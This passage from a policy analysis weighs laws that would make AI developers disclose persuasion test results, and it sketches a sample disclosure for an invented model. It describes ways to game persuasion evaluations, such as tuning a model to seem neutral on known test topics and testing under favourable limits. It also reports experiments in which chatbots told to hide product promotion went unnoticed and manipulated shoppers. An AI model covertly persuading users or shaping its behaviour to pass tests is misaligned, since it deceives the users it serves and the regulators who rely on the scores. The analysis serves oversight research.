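The one exception was that some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, similarly found that bloggers' disclosures could make readers trust their expertise more and find them more persuasive, though the effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A high persuasion score could have the same effect on careless readers, because a chatbot that "beats champion debaters" sounds worth listening to.

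The companies behind a chatbot could behave more like the advisers. A deployer might feel that a public score gave users enough warning, or make its chatbot more persuasive to overcome their scepticism. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. If the campaign then used post-training to raise its chatbot's persuasiveness by 51%, and the gain carried over fully, the shift would be:

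6.3 × 1.51 ≈ 9.5 points

People would still be better off than if they hadn't been warned, though the warning would have lost half its benefit.

Not all experiments on human advisers find that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some experiments suggest feedback, penalties and social norms can limit the harm from disclosure. But they doubt the most favourable results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The same criticism applies to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who showed people the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal, whereas a real campaign would probably word its disclosure more favourably.

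### When a low score reassures too much

A developer could truthfully publish a low score for a very persuasive model. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 only with the instruction to use information, it could have reported a rise of 11 percentage points, the lowest of the four models. A campaign that simply told the model to persuade might have achieved a rise of 20 points.

Limits on the length of replies could also make a model seem less persuasive in tests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI that had to write at human length and speed was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A developer that tested its model under those limits could call it "no more persuasive than a human expert", even though customers would normally use it without the limits.

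Someone reassured by such a claim would probably not notice the mistake during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied.

A low persuasiveness score is most dangerous when people apply it to a use that wasn't tested. A parent might read that a companion app's model hardly changes opinions about housing policy and conclude that it can't talk a teenager into skipping meals. The developer could reduce this risk by listing the tested topics and conditions next to the score, but journalists and advertisers would probably leave them out.

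### When a high score makes people too suspicious

Persuasion is sometimes good for people. A chatbot can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or convince a patient to keep taking his heart pills. If a high published score for persuasiveness made people distrust everything the chatbot told them, they would lose these benefits. Some young people seem to have lost useful treatment in a similar way after the boxed warning on antidepressants.

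The best evidence against this worry comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not noticeably weaken its effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The effect became much smaller only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning.

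By contrast, disclosing the chatbot's aim halved the chatbot's persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on policy. One explanation is that a warning makes people examine the arguments more carefully, which matters less when the evidence is all on one side. If so, warnings would work as one would want. But the two disclosures were worded differently, and only one revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal.

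The test by Costello and colleagues was also fairly small, with 132 people in the group that knew about the AI's aim and 333 in the comparison group. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

A small loss could matter a lot if most conversations are harmless. Suppose that 5% of conversations with chatbots manipulate people and 95% give them good advice, and that each bad conversation does as much harm as a good one does good. A warning halves the harm from the bad conversations but also reduces the benefit of the good ones by a fraction b:

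harm avoided: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

benefit lost: 0.95 × b

The two are equal when b is about 0.026, so a warning on every chatbot would do more harm than good if it reduced the benefit of good advice by even 3%. The balance would be more favourable if a bad conversation could cost someone their savings while a good one only helped them choose a toaster, or if the warning appeared only on chatbots told to persuade, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

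The general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* did not significantly reduce trust in AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, though the true figure could be as high as 2.4. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, general trust in AI fell whether or not people had seen the live alerts. But the researchers measured it after telling everyone, including the people without alerts, about the manipulation. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it couldn't show whether alerts would put people off good advice.

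People may already reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer from the AI, but abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. This gives some reason to worry about making people more suspicious. The experiment with the unhelpful assistant suggests the opposite, so the right amount of suspicion depends on how good the AI is and whether users can find out when it is wrong.

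Some loss of trust would be healthy. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points after it argued against one. People seem to have trusted the AI more when it supported what they already half believed.

### What developers might do to improve their scores

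No law yet makes developers publish a persuasion score, so nobody knows how they would respond to such a law. Developers that sell to campaigns might compete for the highest score. Those worried about bad publicity would want a low score, and they could get one without making their models safer.

A developer could make its model's published persuasiveness score misleadingly low, most simply by choosing a favourable test. It could also train the model to sound neutral on the test's topics while leaving it just as persuasive about everything else. This would be fairly easy if the topics were public and seldom changed. Using fresh topics would make it harder, but would also make scores from different years less comparable.

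A developer could also try to lower its model's score by making answers shorter and less informative. This should work because people change their minds more when a persuader makes more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues in effect tested this when they limited their AI to the length and speed of human messages. The AI became less persuasive, but people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

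Any rule that treats a lower persuasion score as better has a problem, because a model that scored zero would never correct a false belief. The public loses little if a model gets worse at most dangerous tasks, such as helping someone build a weapon. But when a persuasion score falls, it matters whether the model stopped lying or stopped explaining things. Publishing the accuracy of the model's claims beside the score would help readers tell which happened.

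Scores for propensity have another weakness. Suppose a law required propensity to be measured by how often users noticed a chatbot pushing them towards something. When Salvi and colleagues told their models to promote books openly, 22.3% of shoppers reported some bias. When they told the models to hide the promotion, only 14.6% did. The secretive models would score better on this measure, even though 40.7% of their shoppers chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance. An outside judge who read the transcripts might catch bias that the shoppers missed.

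### Which kind of disclosure causes which harm?

Most of these harms depend on what the developer reveals and to whom:

| Trigger | Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A public number | Swindlers choose the most persuasive model | Existing rankings and access to released models limit the extra help |
| A public number | A low score reassures people wrongly | Changing the prompt nearly halved one model's effect |
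| Public methods | Others copy the prompts or the training | Researchers have reused a published prompt, with mixed results |
| Warnings to users | People distrust accurate advice | One small test found no clear loss, but a slight one could matter |
| Warnings to users | People take a high score as a recommendation | Indirect, from experiments on bloggers |
| Any disclosure | The company feels free to persuade harder | Indirect, from experiments on human advisers |
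| Any disclosure | The company adjusts its model to the test, or avoids optional research | Mostly theory |

Keeping the results confidential would prevent the harms that come from making the numbers and methods public, unless the regulator leaked them. It would do less to prevent the last two harms. A developer would have as much reason to adjust its model to avoid a regulator's fine as to avoid bad press, and outsiders would find the adjustment harder to notice.

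## What forms could a disclosure duty take?

A law could require developers to publish any persuasion test results they have. This would be easy to write, but a developer that never tests would have nothing to publish. Requiring an independent test and a short public summary would avoid that problem, though it would be slower and would need testers who don't depend on the developers. How well any design works depends heavily on details such as which updates need a new test and what happens to a company that doesn't run one.

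### Five designs

| Design | Who receives what, and when | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can read every result the developer holds, at release and whenever there is a new one | Researchers, journalists and rivals |
| Standard summary | Anyone can read half a page in a fixed format, at release and after major updates | Outsiders, who can repeat the test on the released model |
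| Report to a regulator | Officials get full results and methods by the time of release, and the public gets a few lines | The regulator |
| Tell deployers | Business customers get the results and advice on safe use with each new version | The customers, if they have the skill |
| Independent testing | A tester gets the model before release, and everyone gets the findings at release | The tester, under a licence from the regulator |

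Politicians and campaigners have proposed versions of several of these, though rarely with persuasion in mind. The America First Policy Institute, in *AI Transparency* (2026), wants the law to make developers publish their evaluation results, so that markets, courts and parents can judge a system without the government dictating its values. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, includes performance on "public or industry standard benchmarks" among its required disclosures. That might not cover persuasion experiments on people. Automated persuasion tests would count as benchmarks, but they give conflicting results about which models are the most persuasive.

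The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments. They could redact trade secrets or anything that endangers public safety, but they would have to explain each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy. The EU's Model Reports rely more on confidentiality.

Researchers and industry have both proposed outside testing. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) want the leading labs to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". OpenAI has asked Congress for compulsory common testing and independent assessment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, but the requests reported there concern security, incidents and alignment, not persuasion.

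The designs differ most in what they do when nobody has run a test:

| Design | If nobody has tested | Pressure to stop testing | Help for misuse | US legal risk | Fast updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | No help | Strong, above all for optional studies | High if it includes prompts and training methods | Moderate on speech, high on trade secrets | New results come out quickly, but nothing forces a new test |
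| Standard summary | Readers learn that there was no test | Strong unless the law also requires the test | Low | Moderate on speech, low on trade secrets | Easy to revise, if updates trigger a test |
| Report to a regulator | Helps if officials can order a test | Weaker, since bad results stay private | Low unless results leak | Low if the report sticks to facts | Officials can accept a rough interim report |
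| Tell deployers | Helps only if customers ask for a test | Weak, since some customers will pay for persuasiveness | High, since some customers want to manipulate people | Fairly low | Results can go out with each version |
| Independent testing | Produces the missing results | None for the required test | Low if the tester withholds its methods | Fairly low on speech, moderate on trade secrets | Slowest |

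Disclosing test results only to deployers would suit a hospital, but a political campaign's texting firm would also get them, while voters would not. Independent testing has a legal advantage in the United States because the tester publishes the findings, so the developer doesn't have to say anything about persuasion. The developer would still have to hand over an unreleased model, and would want a strict confidentiality agreement first.

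Independent testing need not take months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment on 1,500 people in six days. A tester with its software and participants ready could probably do the same before a major release, though not before every small update.

A law can also combine the designs. For example, an independent tester could fill in the standard summary and send its prompts and transcripts to the regulator.

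### Who would use the information?

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes the "action cycle" that a successful policy needs. People have to see the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice their choices and improve its product.

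Restaurant hygiene grades fit this cycle well. A diner who sees a poor grade in the window can eat somewhere else, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. A voter who gets a text from a campaign's chatbot can't choose a different chatbot, and the developer won't notice if she stops replying. A hospital can complete the cycle, because it compares several models before buying and the developers know when they lose the contract.

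Companies sometimes change their behavior before anyone has read their disclosures. Weil and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution before the press and the public had responded to the figures. But they also cite evidence that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may turn away high-risk patients. A developer might similarly lower its model's persuasion score by making the model refuse to discuss vaccines, which would leave worried parents to look for answers elsewhere.

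Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other approaches when experts haven't agreed on a measure. This is a good reason not to require a ranking from automated tests. Experiments on people are closer to having a standard, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were able to reuse the design, policy issues and prompt from Hackenburg's 2025 study of 19 models.

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, then reviewed research on how well such laws work. They conclude that mandatory disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose" because lawmakers, companies and readers all have to do too many difficult things right.

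Part of the trouble is the number of disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes how a federal agency used experiments to design a clearer mortgage form. The form did well in the laboratory, but borrowers signing a real mortgage receive at least 50 forms, and nobody reads them all.

This is a strong argument against showing a persuasion score to everyone who opens a chatbot. It is weaker against a report to a regulator or a hospital, whose staff read technical documents for their job. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would reply that expert intermediaries don't need a disclosure law to do their work. That is mostly true of a released chatbot, but not of an unreleased version without refusals. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general claim ignores many situations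 in which compulsory disclosure seems to work.

Ordinary users would probably gain more from learning what a particular chatbot is trying to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling participants this roughly halved the chatbot's effect. Only the deployer can supply that information, so requiring it would take a separate rule. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's law on political advertising as a model because it requires advertisements to name their sponsors. They also want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a campaign could lie about its chatbot's purpose.

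### A half-page summary

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by a Canadian government department for an international network of official AI testers, advises evaluators to report five things:

- the purpose of the test
- the method
- the exact model and settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflict of interest

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar checklist for tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

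Applied to persuasion, this advice might lead the invented company to publish the following about its next model, Heron 2:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, version of 3 March. We tested it without refusals, while customers get it with refusals switched on. |
| Tester | Our own staff. A laboratory that the regulator chose checked the data. |
| Shift in opinion | 11.0 points out of 100 just after the conversation, compared with a neutral chat (95% interval: 9.3 to 12.7) |
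| Human comparison | Twenty professional canvassers, typing: 7.0 points (5.3 to 8.7) |
| Elicitation | The best of six prompts in a pilot, with no retraining for persuasion. A plain instruction to persuade gave 8.1 points (6.4 to 9.8). |
| Topics and people | Twenty UK policy issues, half of them chosen by the regulator after training ended. 4,000 paid British adults, 1,000 in each of four groups. |
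| Accuracy | 84% of the model's factual claims were accurate, compared with 90% of the canvassers' claims. |
| Ordinary use | We confirmed manipulative tactics in 21 of 5,000 conversations with trial users. Nobody had told the model to persuade. |
| Not tested | Effects after a month, spending, voting, voice, companion apps, repeated conversations, under-18s, people in distress, retrained versions |

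A disclosure would need to give the model's version number so that readers could tell whether the result still applied after an update. It would also need to explain how the test handled refusals, because the score describes what the model can do, not how the version on sale usually behaves. Finally, it would need to name the tester, because a company testing its own product has an interest in the result.

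**Shift in opinion.** The interval stops readers from making too much of small differences. Suppose that a rival reports 12.5 points with the same margin of 1.7. The margin on the difference between the two models is then:

√(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 points

The gap is only 1.5 points, so a hospital has no good reason to think Heron 2 is the less persuasive of the two.

**Human comparison.** Comparing the model with a canvasser helps readers because few people know whether 11 points is a lot, but most have some idea of what a canvasser does. The word "typing" is important because canvassers might do much better in speech. This line is the most expensive to produce. At the rates in earlier experiments, the 4,000 participants would cost about $15,000 for 14-minute conversations. The canvassers would cost about £33,000 if each handled one conversation at a time. A regulator could save money by paying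 for one human benchmark that every developer used.

**Elicitation.** The two prompts roughly show what a careless customer and a determined one could achieve. The developer would give the exact wording only to the regulator, since a propagandist could copy it. When a developer withholds details for safety reasons, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the public report.

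**Topics and people.** The regulator chose half of the topics after training ended so that the developer couldn't tailor the model to them. ISED Canada similarly recommends keeping some test questions secret, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models. A hospital in India can also tell from the description of the participants that it shouldn't rely too heavily on the result.

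A disclosure could cover accuracy as well as persuasiveness, because a model can score highly on persuasiveness by explaining things well or by making things up. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less so.

**Ordinary use.** Twenty-one conversations in 5,000 is 0.42%, or 4,200 per million. The true rate could be higher, because software would normally pick out suspicious conversations for people to check, and the reviewers would never see those it missed. Even if they read another 1,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing, the software could still be missing about 3 in every 1,000. The company should replace this line after release, because trial users may not be typical.

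The **"Not tested"** line is for parents who might otherwise assume that a result about housing policy covers a companion app. Regulators can also use it to see which tests to ask for next.

A summary can be complete and still describe a poor experiment. McCaslin and colleagues likewise note that their checklist assesses the quality of the report, not of the test. An outside check of the experiment is therefore more useful than extra lines in the summary.

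### Which developers, and which updates?

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of its duties apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its strictest rules start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would also focus on the largest models and protect small deployers and researchers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of its sponsors.

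Spending limits like these spare a university group the cost of testing, but they don't fit persuasion well. A small company could retrain a downloadable model to be more persuasive, put it in a popular companion app and stay far below the limits. A threshold based on the number of users would catch that company. The Next Web complains that the rules OpenAI wants would be easy for a large company to meet and hard for a small one. That worry is reasonable for elaborate safety programmes, but less so for an experiment that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

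Congress would also have to name persuasion in the law. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, so it covers mass casualties and billion-dollar losses but not influence on opinions. According to MLex (2026), the bill hadn't advanced by September 2026 and would override state laws that impose new frontier AI transparency duties on developers. If it passed unchanged, it might therefore stop states from requiring persuasion tests while requiring none itself.

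What triggers a disclosure matters just as much. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. It defines a substantial modification by how the developer deploys the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature. Opening a model to fine-tuning is a sensible trigger for persuasion, since customers could then retrain it to persuade. But the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not have counted, because it changed the model's behaviour rather than how it was deployed.

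A disclosure rule could require developers to run a cheap automated test of persuasiveness after every update, and to repeat a persuasion experiment on people if the automated score changed by more than a set amount. The score should always be compared with that of the last version tested on people. If it were compared with the previous update instead, a developer could release five updates that each added 1 point without ever exceeding a 2-point limit. Repeating the experiment at fixed intervals, such as every six months, would catch changes that the automated test missed.

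### Bad results and missing tests

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has hidden a bad result or made only a weak effort to bring out a model's full persuasive ability in testing. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks" from frontier models, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). An employee who revealed that a chatbot was unusually good at changing votes might not be protected. A disclosure law should therefore protect anyone who reports a missing or misleading persuasion test, without requiring proof that the model is dangerous.

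Outside testers need a different kind of protection, because they may depend on the companies they test. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI provided for free. Nothing suggests that the free access influenced the findings, but a company can refuse to provide it next time.

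In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, on independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. The FRONTIER Act would bar companies and their compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar companies from making payment depend on the audit's results. A persuasion law could go further by having developers pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose the tester.

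Developers that honestly report bad results also need some protection. If a high persuasion score automatically led to a fine, developers would focus on lowering the score. The law should penalize developers for skipping tests or filing false reports, and let the regulator decide what to do about a persuasive model.

The fine for not testing has to be larger than what a company expects to lose by testing. Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance of a bad result that would cost it $50 million in contracts. Its expected loss from testing is $20 million, far more than the price of the experiment. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day, which would reach $20 million in 20 days. At the $15,107 a day that American drug companies can face for not posting trial results, it would take more than three and a half years.

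Either fine works only if someone collects it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also impose steep daily fines, but it doesn't rely on them alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers of the largest systems would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them.
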